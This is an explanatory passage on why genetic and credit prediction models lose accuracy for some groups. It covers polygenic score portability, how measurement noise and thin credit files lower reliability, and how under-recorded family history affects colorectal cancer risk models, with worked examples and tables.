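Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019) warned in *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities* that scores were many times more accurate for people of European ancestry than for others. Across 17 mostly biological traits, they found that accuracy was lower by about 37% for people of South Asian ancestry, 50% for East Asian ancestry and 78% for African ancestry, as summarised by Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025) in *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*.

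Alemu and colleagues tested a wider range of traits, 47 in all, including education and behaviour. In the UK Biobank, scores based on European data kept an average of 54% of their accuracy for people of South Asian ancestry, 31% for East Asian ancestry and 28% for African ancestry. Scores for cognition and education lost the most accuracy, keeping only 12% for African ancestry, while scores for blood measurements kept 36%. Saunders and colleagues found a steeper drop for smoking and drinking. Their European scores kept 36% of their accuracy for people in the All of Us study's "American" ancestry group, 22.5% for East Asian ancestry and 3.8% for African ancestry.

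Accuracy declines gradually as a person's DNA differs more from the training data, a pattern that averages for such broad groups hide. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, built scores for 84 traits from 371,018 white British people and applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. They measured how far each patient's DNA lay from the centre of the British training data, using the 20 main dimensions of genetic variation. The correlation between this distance and the accuracy of a person's score averaged −0.95 across the traits. Even among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower for the most distant tenth than for the closest tenth. Scores were about as accurate for the most distant patients of European ancestry as for the closest Hispanic patients.

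That correlation is so strong partly because of how Ding and colleagues define accuracy. They calculate it for each person from a statistical model instead of comparing predictions with actual outcomes. In a simple version of the model, distance from the training data is part of the formula for accuracy. The model also assumes that variants have the same effects in everyone, so the results are an upper limit on accuracy. Still, in simulations the calculated values closely matched accuracy measured in the usual way. The approach also gives an accuracy for the 6% of patients who did not fit any ancestry group and so had no group average to use.

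### Dividing the loss among its causes

Alemu and colleagues asked how much of the loss comes from stand-ins and variant frequencies. Adapting a formula from earlier research, they calculated the relative accuracy a score would have if populations differed only in these two respects. They then compared the expected loss with the observed one:

$$\text{share explained}=\frac{1-\text{expected relative accuracy}}{1-\text{observed relative accuracy}}$$

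For East Asian ancestry, the expected relative accuracy averaged 79% and the observed figure was 31%. The two genetic differences would therefore cause 21 of the 69 percentage points of loss, or about 30%. Alemu and colleagues calculated this share separately for each trait, keeping only traits with a clear loss, and obtained averages of 83% for African ancestry, 33% for East Asian and 25% for South Asian.

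So the group with the largest loss of accuracy is also the one for which these two causes explain most of the loss. The calculation is approximate because nobody knows which variants are causal, so the researchers used the neighbours of the strongest signals as candidates. For some kinds of cholesterol in people of African ancestry, the share of the loss explained was well above 100%, which means the scores lost less accuracy than the formula predicted.

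The rest of the loss could come from different causal effects or from differences in *heritability*, the share of a trait's variation due to genetic differences. Heritability depends on circumstances as well as genes, since a trait becomes less heritable if people's environments vary more. For height in people of African ancestry, adding heritability to the calculation explained nearly all of the loss. The Asian samples were too small to give a reliable answer for most traits, and the East Asian sample had only 2,216 people.

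Some of the weights may also reflect environment. Ordinary studies compare people from different families, so a variant can get a weight because it is common in families that eat differently or live in a different place. Studies that compare members of the same family avoid this. When Alemu and colleagues used weights from family studies to predict body mass index, relative accuracy for people of African ancestry rose from 5% to 34%. This was their only comparison that stayed statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and the family-based scores were generally weaker for everyone. Still, the result suggests that part of what looks like a genetic gap can come from social patterns in the original sample.

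Hu, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes*, tested directly whether causal effects differ between populations. They studied 8,003 UK Biobank participants with mixed ancestry, on average about 84% sub-Saharan African and 12% European. They identified the African and European stretches of each person's DNA and scored them separately, using weights from white British participants. If a different environment or genetic background had changed what the variants do, the European stretches should have predicted less well in these people than in Europeans, but they predicted almost exactly as well. Across 53 traits, the estimated correlation between the two populations' effects was 0.98, with a margin of 0.07. The African stretches were only about a third as predictive, which points to poor stand-ins for the causal variants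 and different variant frequencies.

This is good evidence, but it covers measured traits such as height and blood counts in people living in one country. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that effects might differ more between countries, and that earlier studies using other methods often found much lower correlations, including one of about 50% across 26 traits. Shi, Gazal and colleagues (2021), in *Population-specific causal disease effect sizes in functionally important regions impacted by selection*, also argue that some effects are specific to a population. *Similarity and diversity of genetic architecture for complex traits* (2023) reports an average correlation of 0.61 between East Asian and European populations, even among variants linked to a trait in both populations. But the variants measured include stand-ins for causal variants, so a correlation below 1 does not prove that the causal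 effects differ.

The data researchers need depends on why the scores predict less accurately in other populations. If causal effects are the same everywhere, researchers could reuse the European weights once they had identified the causal variants, but if effects differ, they need to estimate the weights again in each population.

### What more diverse data have achieved

Recent scores use data from several ancestries. *Multi-ancestry polygenic risk scores for the prediction of type 2 diabetes* (2025) combined studies with 360,000 people who had the disease and 1.8 million who did not, 41% of them of non-European ancestry. Scores built from a single ancestry had limited power for people of African, South Asian and mixed American ancestry. Adding data from all five ancestries improved prediction in every group.

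The score still separated high-risk people from the rest less sharply in people of African and South Asian ancestry. Among people of European, East Asian or mixed American ancestry, those at the 97.5th percentile of the score had six times the diabetes risk of those in the middle half. For African and South Asian ancestry, the risk was at least three times as high. The score could be useful in those two groups anyway, because diabetes is often more common in non-European populations, and tripling a high risk can add as many cases as multiplying a lower one by six.

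For prostate cancer, *Validation and context-dependent effects of a prostate cancer polygenic risk score* (2026) tested a multi-ancestry score of 451 variants in All of Us, on 7,577 men with the disease and 90,608 people without it. In all six ancestry groups, the odds of prostate cancer rose with the score, by a factor of 1.61 (Middle Eastern ancestry) to 2.19 (American ancestry) per standard deviation. The lower figure has a margin of error from 1.02 to 2.64, so the two groups may not differ. The researchers found no sign that the score worked differently by income, education or insurance. It seemed to predict somewhat better for people who had recently used health care (odds ratio 2.21) than for those who had not (1.88), but the difference was of borderline significance.

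### When borrowing data stops helping

A hospital system outside Europe might have genetic data on a few thousand patients and access to hundreds of thousands of European records. *Transfer learning for genomic prediction in underrepresented populations* (Phloyphisut and McLean, 2026), a Google Research study, tested whether to combine them. Its target population was Japanese, and the data came from Biobank Japan, which covers nearly 200,000 people. The researchers used the European participants in the UK Biobank to select variants for eight traits, including body mass index, blood pressure and cholesterol. They then estimated the weights from many mixtures of Japanese and British records, and tested every score on the same set of Japanese people, whose records they had held back.

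With 5,000 Japanese participants, adding British records improved predictions. For HDL cholesterol, this benefit was gone by 15,000 Japanese participants. Beyond that point, adding more than 5,000 British participants made predictions worse than using Japanese records alone. The same reversal appeared for all eight traits, but at different numbers of Japanese participants. For traits with similar genetics in the two populations, such as body mass index, British records kept helping until there were 25,000 to 40,000 Japanese participants or more. The reversal came at much smaller numbers for cholesterol and blood glucose, whose genetics differ more between the two populations.

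A simplified calculation shows why there is a turning point. Suppose researchers want the weight of one variant in group B. They have *n*<sub>B</sub> records from B and *n*<sub>A</sub> from A, and the true weights in the two groups differ by *d*. With suitable units, a weight estimated from *n* records has an expected squared error of about 1/*n*. Pooling the records reduces this instability but pulls the estimate towards A's weight, in proportion to A's share of the records. The expected squared errors for B are

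$$\text{B alone: }\frac{1}{n_B}\qquad\qquad\text{pooled: }\frac{1}{n_A+n_B}+\left(\frac{n_A}{n_A+n_B}\right)^2 d^2.$$

Some algebra shows that pooling is better for B exactly when

$$d^2<\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}.$$

The table gives the errors, multiplied by 10,000, when A has 100,000 records.

| Records from B | B alone | Pooled, *d* = 0.01 | Pooled, *d* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 4.00 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
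| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 40,000 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Pooling stops helping at about 11,000 records from B with the larger difference and at about 67,000 with the smaller one, so no single sample size works as a general threshold. Researchers can also give A's records partial weight, and the best weight falls as B's own data grow. Phloyphisut and McLean similarly found that the most helpful number of British participants fell as the number of Japanese participants rose.

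Their result has two limits. The variants were selected in the European data even when their weights were estimated only from Japanese records, so the experiment does not show that 15,000 Japanese participants are enough to build a good score from scratch. The people in the test also came from the same biobank as those in the Japanese training data. The two groups shared a country, a diet and a way of recording measurements as well as an ancestry, and any of these could make the local records more useful.

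Letting the Japanese data help select the variants substantially improved the predictions for cholesterol, because it picked up variants that the European study had missed. The researchers also tried PRS-CSx, a method that gives each population its own weights and then combines the resulting scores. This avoids using one set of compromise weights for both groups, but it needs more data. With fewer than 25,000 Japanese participants, it did worse than the best simpler method for every trait except body mass index. As the number approached 100,000, PRS-CSx matched or beat the other methods for every trait except blood glucose.

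Other data show the same reversal. *All of Us diversity and scale improve polygenic prediction contextually* compared scores for 32 traits and diseases built from All of Us alone with scores that added the UK Biobank. For some traits in people of African ancestry, scores from All of Us alone, the smaller and more diverse dataset, predicted better. The score for the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, had an *R*² of 0.055, and adding the UK Biobank lowered it to 0.035. This trait is influenced by a few variants with large effects that are more common in people of African ancestry, and the UK Biobank's mostly European records dilute the evidence about them.

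## When a group's records are noisier or thinner

A genetic variant that only loosely tracks the one affecting a disease is a poor measurement of it, and many ordinary records are poor measurements too. Some pupils take an exam on a bad day, and a late payment can mean that someone is short of money or that a bill went to the wrong address. *Measurement noise* is random error like this, which cancels out on average. (Records that systematically omit events are a different problem.) If one group's records are noisier, or there are fewer of them per person, a model has less information about each person in that group.

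### How noise weakens a feature

Suppose a lender wants to know how well each applicant manages money. Call the true level *z*. The lender sees only a recorded score *x*, which is *z* plus random noise, and uses it to predict an outcome that rises by β for each unit of *z*. Least squares sets the slope of the fitted line to the covariance of score and outcome divided by the variance of the score. The noise is unrelated to the outcome, so the covariance is the same as it would be without noise. But the noise adds to the variance of the score, so the slope shrinks:

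$$\text{fitted slope}=\beta\times\frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance}+\text{noise variance}}.$$

The fraction is the score's *reliability*, which is 1 for a perfect measurement and near 0 for one that is almost all noise. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, point out that the shrinkage remains even with unlimited training data. The flatter line is the best use of a noisy score.

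The same fraction gives the best estimate of a person's true level:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{group average}+\text{reliability}\times(\text{recorded score}-\text{group average}).$$

A noisy score therefore pulls the estimate towards the person's group average. Suppose *z* has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1.1 in group B.

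| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Estimate for a recorded score of 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Estimate for a recorded score of −2 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| Share with an estimate above 1 | 13% | 7% |
| Share with an estimate above −1 | 87% | 93% |

An applicant whose true level is 2 will have a recorded score of 2 on average, so the lender underrates such people by 0.4 in A and by 1.1 in B. It overrates people with a true level of −2 by the same amounts. These errors cancel out within each group, but the lender's cutoff determines who benefits. In both groups, 16% of people have a true level above 1. A lender that requires an estimate above 1 accepts 13% of A and 7% of B, while one that requires an estimate above −1 accepts more of B than of A.

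These estimates assume the lender knows which group each applicant belongs to and how noisy that group's records are. A group-blind lender has to use one slope for everyone. If 90% of applicants come from A, that slope is about 0.74, and a recorded score of 2 gives an estimate of 1.5. That is too high for B, where people with that score have a true level of 0.9 on average. People in A and B with the same true level now get the same estimate on average, but the estimates vary more from person to person in B.

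Repeating a measurement makes it more reliable. Averaging *k* independent scores divides the noise variance by *k*, so the lender would need to average about five scores for each member of B to match the reliability of one score in A. A credit file is in effect a set of repeated measurements. Each loan or card adds evidence about how someone handles debt, so a file with few accounts can be noisy even if every entry is correct.

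### Equal noise and unequal averages

Noise can distort predictions even when it is the same for everybody. Suppose groups A and B are equal in size, with average true levels of 1 and −1. Within each group the true variance is 1, everyone's scores have a noise variance of 0.5, and β is 1. Across both groups, the true variance is 2 and the score variance is 2.5, so a group-blind line has a slope of 0.8. The line under-predicts for A, averaging 0.8 where the true average is 1, and over-predicts for B, averaging −0.8 where the true average is −1.

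Khani and Liang prove the general rule. With a single feature, the difference between the groups' average errors is

$$(1-\text{reliability})\times\beta\times(\text{difference in average true levels}),$$

which here is 0.2 × 1 × 2 = 0.4. This is one possible reason why admissions tests over-predict Black students' grades.

A group-aware model that gives each group its own intercept removes these average errors, but it then treats similar people differently.

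| | Group-blind | Group-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for A | 0.2 too low | 0 |
| Average error for B | 0.2 too high | 0 |
| Average prediction for members of A whose true level is 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Average prediction for members of B whose true level is 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

Khani and Liang tested this by adding random noise to the features in data on crime rates in 1,994 American communities, the grades of 20,798 law students and the grades of 649 secondary school pupils. In the model without group membership, the noise widened the gap between the two groups' average errors in every comparison except the one between male and female law students, who had similar averages to begin with. The model that included group membership relied on it more as the noise increased.

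A group-aware model's predictions can also reflect an inequality that has ended. If B's circumstances improve until its average equals A's, a group-aware model fitted to the old records still predicts a level 0.67 lower for members of B than for members of A with the same true level. A group-blind model treats the two groups alike as soon as their circumstances are alike. As the lender adds new records, the group-aware model's error shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of old records left in the training data.

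### Statistical discrimination, with and without group membership

In 1977 the economists Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain used a noisy score to explain *statistical discrimination*, in which an employer treats people differently because of what is typical of their group rather than out of dislike. As *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) restates their theory, a rational employer who sees a noisy test score and knows the applicant's group combines the score with the group's average to estimate the applicant's ability. The employer then treats applicants with the same true ability differently, even though it gives the same treatment to everyone with the same expected ability.

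Reich shows that hiding group membership often does not prevent this. The recorded features, such as income, savings and debts, may already account for the whole difference in average ability between the groups. Knowing the group then does not improve the prediction, and the group-blind prediction is right on average for each group. But it also pulls each person's score towards their own group's average, so people from the group with the lower average get lower scores than equally able people from the other group.

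In Reich's example, average ability is 0 in one group and −1 in the other, and the scores capture half of the variation in ability within each group. Someone with an ability of 1 would score 0.5 on average in the higher group and 0 in the lower. Suppose everyone with an ability above 0 would repay a loan, and the lender approves only people who score above 1. Among people who would repay, it then lends to 29% in the higher group and 9% in the lower. If the scores captured 80% of the variation in the lower group, that 9% would rise to 23%.

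Reich found the same pattern in an American household survey. A model used total assets, total debt and monthly income to predict who would report two years later that they had paid their rent or mortgage and utility bills. About 93% of people with some education beyond high school did so, against 89% of the rest. At every cutoff, the model was less likely to approve less-educated people who went on to pay than more-educated people who did. Reich then gave the model much more information about the less-educated group, including food security, family structure and use of social programmes. Its mean squared error for them fell from 0.098 to 0.092, and at many cutoffs it approved more of those who would pay. The gain was smaller at lenient cutoffs, because more accurate scores are more spread out and some of them fall below a low cutoff. The improvement was modest, and many applicants would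 not want a lender to ask the extra questions.

Bakker and colleagues found both patterns in American credit scores. The scores understate Black borrowers' risk as a group, but they also rate reliable Black borrowers below reliable White ones. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that noise is the cause. Any imperfect score tends to underrate reliable people more if their group has lower average reliability, and repayment may differ for reasons that credit files don't record.

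### Fifty million credit files

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested whether credit scores are noisier for some Americans than for others. They studied VantageScore 3.0, linking the credit files of 50 million people, from 2009 to 2017, to property records and a marketing database. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, combined all minorities into one group, and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by estimated income.

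A lender never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid, but leaving them out would distort the comparison, since lenders do not approve applicants at random. Blattner and Nelson therefore looked at how all mortgage applicants, including those refused, handled their credit cards, car loans and home-equity loans over the next two years. They counted anyone at least 90 days late on one of these as a defaulter. This is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default. Among approved applicants, 42% of those who defaulted on another loan also fell behind on their mortgage, and they made up only 35% of all those who fell behind on a mortgage. The researchers also had to infer refusals, counting one whenever a mortgage lender checked someone's file and no new mortgage appeared within three quarters. That would include people who changed their minds.

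The scores ranked minority and low-income applicants less accurately. The AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants, 7% lower than the 0.863 for others. For low-income applicants it was 0.787, 9% lower than the 0.868 for the rest. The racial gap was only 3% when Blattner and Nelson used borrowers' self-reported race. That comparison covered only approved borrowers, among whom they generally found smaller gaps, so it doesn't contradict the main result, though it makes the size of the racial gap less certain.

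They then checked whether a better-fitted model could close the gap. They trained several models, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on 219 facts from the credit files of about 365,000 applicants.

| Model | AUC: non-minority | AUC: minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| XGBoost, pooled | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost, separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
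| XGBoost, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Separate models and reweighting made almost no difference, and the results for low-income applicants were similar. The separate models used similar features in similar ways, so the gap does not seem to come from features that mean different things in different groups. We should expect these results if noise is the cause. A separate model can learn to give B's scores less weight, but shrinking every B score towards the same average leaves their order unchanged, and AUC depends only on the order. A pooled model that includes the number of accounts a person has can also learn to discount thin files without data on anyone's group.

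XGBoost, the better algorithm, ranked minority applicants more accurately than VantageScore ranked everyone else. Albanesi and Vamossy's machine-learning model also improved accuracy for minority and low-income borrowers. An algorithm can improve predictions for a disadvantaged group while leaving most of the gap in place.

### What the files contained

Credit scores were more accurate for people with more accounts on file. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people with a past default. The AUC was 0.72 for those who had once been at least 90 days late and 0.82 for those with no default on file.

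Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' credit files into nine kinds, according to how full they were, whether they included a mortgage and whether they showed past defaults. By their own rough calculation, differences in the mix of files between groups accounted for 46% of the gap in AUC between minority and other applicants, and 53% of the gap between low-income applicants and the rest.

Minority applicants in the study differed from others in missed payments as well as in how thin their files were, though people often sum it up by saying that minorities have thin files. Thin files with no defaults were about equally common among minority applicants (14%) and others (15%). But 24% of minority applicants had a thin file with a serious past default, compared with 11% of others, and 11% had a full file with a mortgage and no default, compared with 25% of others. Among low-income applicants,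 thin files without defaults were more common, at 25% against 15%.

The other half of the gap appeared mainly among people with no defaults on file. For thin files without defaults, the AUC was 0.752 for minority applicants and 0.827 for others. In an earlier draft, Blattner and Nelson argued that this was partly due to differences in which defaults reach the credit bureaus. But the gap did not shrink when they later added records from a bureau that covers payday loans (small, expensive loans that ordinary credit files usually omit). They now think that disadvantaged groups may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict from any file. Their evidence is only suggestive, and they could not rule out that other data, such as bank-account records, would help.

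### How much the noise costs

To estimate the effect on lending, Blattner and Nelson modeled a lender that combines a credit score with other information about each applicant. They needed to know how risky barely approved applicants were, and they used the US Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 to find out. Under the Act, regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. The extra loans go to people the bank would otherwise have narrowly refused. If the bank's information were worthless, these borrowers would default no more often than its average borrower, and the gap widens as the information becomes more informative.

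By the model's estimate, the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large in minority applicants' scores as in other applicants' scores. The ratio was the same in the earlier example of groups A and B, but here the noise was much smaller relative to the real differences between people. The estimated variances imply reliabilities of about 0.87 for minority applicants and 0.98 for others, compared with 0.45 and 0.80 in the example.

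Blattner and Nelson then calculated what would happen if scores were equally precise for both groups and the lender reset its cutoffs to break even.

| | Minority: now | Minority: equal precision | Low-income: now | Low-income: equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Gap to the comparison group, in percentage points | 17.1 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 17.0 |
| Rate of wrongful refusals | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
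| Rate of wrongful approvals | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

A wrongful refusal is turning down someone whose true risk was acceptable, and a wrongful approval is accepting someone whose true risk was too high. For minority applicants, the gap in approvals falls by nearly half, which is the basis for the study's headline claim that equal precision could halve disparities for disadvantaged groups. For low-income applicants, the gap hardly changes and wrongful refusals become more common. The low-income estimates are also less certain, because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

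The calculation holds everything else constant, including how risky applicants are. It assumes competitive lenders and particular bell-shaped distributions of risk and noise, ignores interest rates, and uses data on refinancing, not first-time purchases. These limits make the estimated size of the effect less certain than the finding that noise matters for minority applicants.

Lenders' information beyond credit scores already makes up for some of the noise. When Blattner and Nelson removed it from the model, the rate of wrongful refusals rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income ones. Among borrowers whom banks only just approved, they found similar default rates for minority borrowers (6.9%) and others (6.3%). This appears to conflict with Bakker and colleagues' finding that, in the general population, Black borrowers default more often than White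 borrowers with the same score. Bakker and colleagues suggest that loan officers' additional information or selection procedures offset the difference.

Whether better information would help Black borrowers depends on the kind of information, which is why the two studies also seem to disagree on this point. Bakker and colleagues estimate that adding the predictive information in race would widen the gap in average scores. Race is informative about a group's average, so adding it moves all the group's scores in the same direction. Blattner and Nelson find that more precise scores would raise minority approvals. A fuller credit file helps to tell the group's members apart, so their scores spread out, and if the cutoff is above the group's average, more of them will clear it.

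### How a refusal keeps a file thin

When lenders refuse someone, that person gains no new record of repaying. Suppose people's true skill at managing money has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and each account on file is an independent measurement of that skill with a noise variance of 1. A lender approves anyone whose estimated skill is above 1. Two applicants both have a true skill of 1.5, so both deserve a loan.

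| Accounts on file | Reliability | Average estimate | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 75% |

If the lender refuses the applicant with one account, that person's file is no fuller the next time they apply, and the lender will probably refuse again. The other applicant gets a loan, and repaying it makes the next approval more likely. Two equally reliable people can keep getting different decisions for years because one started with fewer accounts. Immigrants to the United States start with none on file, since American credit bureaus generally can't see foreign credit histories.

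Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), based on an interview with Blattner, adds that one old missed payment can do disproportionate damage to a thin file, which contains little else to offset it. Blattner and Nelson call the cycle "credit score hysteresis", after the economic term for unemployment that outlasts its original cause. They propose it as an implication of their results and did not follow people over time to measure it.

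Bakker and colleagues doubt that thin credit files are the original cause of the problem. They suggest that early missed payments may lead lenders to restrict credit, which then leaves the file thin. By age 25, 69% of Black Americans had a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report, against 31% of White Americans. Differences in income over more than a decade explained only 30% of the racial gap in repayment. Most people had a credit score by their mid-thirties, including 93% of Black and 96% of White 35-year-olds in 2020. Scores understated racial differences in default most for people in their twenties, whose files are shortest. The error levelled off by about age 30, but longer files did not remove it.

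The two explanations are compatible. A missed payment at 22 could start the cycle, and refusals could then keep it going. The explanations have different policy implications, though, because fuller files would help people whom lenders misjudge but would not prevent the early missed payments.

### Adding to a thin file

A lender could look at payments that credit files usually leave out, such as rent, or at the money going in and out of a bank account. For someone with one credit card, several years of rent payments could supply the repeated measurements that the file lacks. The benefit would depend on how well the new data predict default and how much they add to what the lender already knows. The payday-loan records that Blattner and Nelson tried did not narrow the gap. New data can also count against people, since a full rent record would include missed payments. Unpaid phone, utility and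 medical bills already account for many early delinquencies, according to Bakker and colleagues.

Another approach is to help people create new credit records. A *credit-builder loan* is a small loan meant mainly to give the borrower a history of repayment. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues report a randomised experiment that encouraged some people to take one. On average, this had no effect on their credit scores, but effects varied widely, depending mainly on whether people were already repaying instalment loans. The new loan also caused some borrowers to fall behind on existing debts, because even a small extra monthly payment was too much for them. Those missed payments can then appear on the credit record the loan was meant to build.

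Lenders can also collect the information themselves. Blattner suggested to Stanford HAI that banks could approve some applicants with fairly low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do. This would produce records for people whom lenders now refuse and show whether those refusals were justified. The bank would bear the losses on loans that failed, and borrowers who defaulted would have a worse record than before.

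## When one group's records leave things out

*Under-recording* means that an event or condition occurred but is missing from the record. A medical file that lists no heart disease may belong to someone with a healthy heart, or to someone whose heart disease was never diagnosed because they couldn't afford a cardiologist. A model trained on such files treats both people as free of heart disease. These omissions don't cancel out on average, as measurement noise does, because they all make the disease look less common than it is.

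Under-recording also differs from a marked gap. If a doctor writes "not asked", an analyst can see that the information is missing and allow for it, but if the file says "no", the analyst can't tell whether that is true. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that research on missing data and fairness has mostly assumed marked gaps.

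### What a false "no" does to a prediction

Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups, A and B, have a parent who had a certain disease. Over ten years, 4% of people with an affected parent develop the disease, compared with 2% of everyone else. Doctors record every affected parent in group A but only a random half of those in group B. The table shows 10,000 people from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
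|---|---|---|
| People with an affected parent on file | 1,000 | 500 |
| Number who develop the disease | 40 (4%) | 20 (4%) |
| People with no affected parent on file | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Number who develop the disease | 180 (2%) | 200 (2.1%) |

Of the 9,500 people in B with no recorded affected parent, 500 do have one, which raises the average risk in that row to 2.1%. A group-blind model fitted mainly to A's records predicts a 2% risk for everyone in the row, so it expects 190 cases when there are 200. The average error is small, but all of it comes from those 500 people, whose true risk is twice their predicted risk. If a clinic screens everyone with a predicted risk above 3%, it screens 10% of A but only 5% of B, although 10% of each group has a risk of 4%.

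A group-aware model can learn that the risk among B's apparent negatives is 2.1%. Its predictions are then right on average, but it still can't identify the 500 people. The AUC is 0.54 for A and 0.52 for B with either model.

Gaps in the records would do less damage if they were marked. Suppose B's doctors asked only half their patients about their parents and wrote "not asked" for the other 5,000. The model could then predict 4% for patients who reported an affected parent, 2% for those who said no, and 2.2% for those who weren't asked. All three predictions would be correct, and the clinic would know which patients it still needed to ask.

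How much under-recording weakens a feature depends on how common the condition is. Let *q* be the share of a group that has the condition and *m* the share of those cases that doctors record. If they miss cases at random, the difference in risk between people with and without the condition on file is

$$\text{observed difference}=\text{true difference}\times\frac{1-q}{1-mq}.$$

In group B, the fraction is 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, so the difference shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.89. Even if doctors missed nearly every case, the fraction would not fall below 0.9. Missed cases shrink the difference much more when the condition is common. If 90% of the group had an affected parent and doctors recorded half of them, the difference would shrink from 2 points to 0.36, because most people recorded as negative would really be positive. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease-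 and exposure misclassification* derives a similar rule for vaccine studies, where missed vaccinations distort the results most when most people are vaccinated.

### Family history and colorectal cancer

People whose parents or siblings had colorectal cancer have a higher risk of it, and doctors often screen them earlier or more frequently. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) suspected that information about family history is less reliable for Black Americans. A doctor may not have asked, or the patient may not know. A record showing no family history would then be less reassuring for a Black patient than for a White one.

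The data came from a study of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black and 31% White. Most had joined the study through community health centres, and none had previously had colorectal cancer. Within ten years, 1.5% of the Black participants and 1.3% of the White participants developed it, although the Black participants were younger. Yet 5.9% of Black participants reported a parent or sibling with colorectal cancer, compared with 8.4% of White participants, and more Black participants said they did not know (7.2% compared with 4.4%). The main analysis counted "don't know" as "no".

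Among White participants of the same age, those who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer (margin of error 1.25 to 2.38). The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and for a rare disease, a ratio of odds is nearly the same as a ratio of risks. Among Black participants, the odds ratio was 0.98 (margin of error 0.72 to 1.29), so a reported family history did not help predict the cancer.

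Zink and colleagues then fitted two models to predict ten-year risk from age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. One was group-blind, while the other added race and let the effect of family history differ by group.

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| AUC, White participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| AUC, all participants | 0.606 | 0.613 |
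| Black share of the top half of predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

The group-blind model multiplied the predicted odds by 1.26 for everyone with a family history, a factor that was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. Overall, the model underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. Adding race improved calibration for both groups and moved many more Black participants into the top half of predicted risk, where they would be more likely to get screening.

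Including race hardly improved the ranking of Black participants, because raising all their predicted risks together does not change their order. Their AUC could improve mainly through the separate effect of family history, which only 5.9% of them reported. An AUC of 0.61 is low for either model.

The large shift in the top half probably has little to do with family history. Among participants who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White participants. Under-recording can explain only a small part of this difference, because in the worked example it raised the risk among B's apparent negatives by 5%. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher odds to several causes, including unequal screening, access to care and environment. Including race therefore improved the model largely by capturing a difference in risk that the other features missed.

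### Could under-recording alone explain the result?

Zink and colleagues conclude that unequal under-reporting of family history is an important and robust contributor to their results, but the formula suggests it cannot be the main one. Suppose a family history truly multiplies Black participants' risk by 1.74, and only half of the Black participants who have one report it. The observed ratio would still be about 1.66. It would fall to 1.29, the top of the margin of error, only if nearly half of the Black participants who reported no family history actually had one. If people fail to report at random, no amount of under-reporting can push the ratio below 1.

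False reports of a family history do more damage when the condition is rare. Suppose doctors in the worked example record every affected parent but also wrongly record one for 5% of people who don't have one. People with an affected parent on file then have a risk of 3.4% instead of 4%, a bigger change than when doctors missed half the affected parents. Such mistakes do happen. *Colorectal cancer ascertainment through cancer registries, hospital episode statistics, and self-reporting* found that only 69% of British women who reported by post that they had had colorectal cancer were right, and that some had mistaken a benign polyp for cancer. But these women were describing their own health, and there is no evidence here that Black Americans make more such mistakes about their relatives.

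Even a perfectly recorded family history might also predict less for Black participants, if more of their cancers come from causes that do not run in families, such as missed screening. Chance may have played a part too, since the percentages imply that only about 50 Black participants with a reported family history developed the cancer.

The researchers tested several of these possibilities. They added education, income and health insurance to the model, and they tried treating "don't know" as a separate answer and as a "yes". In case some cancers were missing from the data, they repeated the analysis once with only cancers from follow-up surveys and once with only those from state registries. An earlier version of the study, *Race Corrections in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities* (2023), also describes a check with a different kind of model that accounts for when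 each cancer appeared. Family history remained more predictive for White participants in all of these checks.

These checks make it less likely that the difference between the groups comes only from one modelling choice. They don't show that under-reporting caused it, because nobody compared participants' answers with their relatives' medical records. Treating "don't know" answers differently can't correct a mistaken "no" or "yes".

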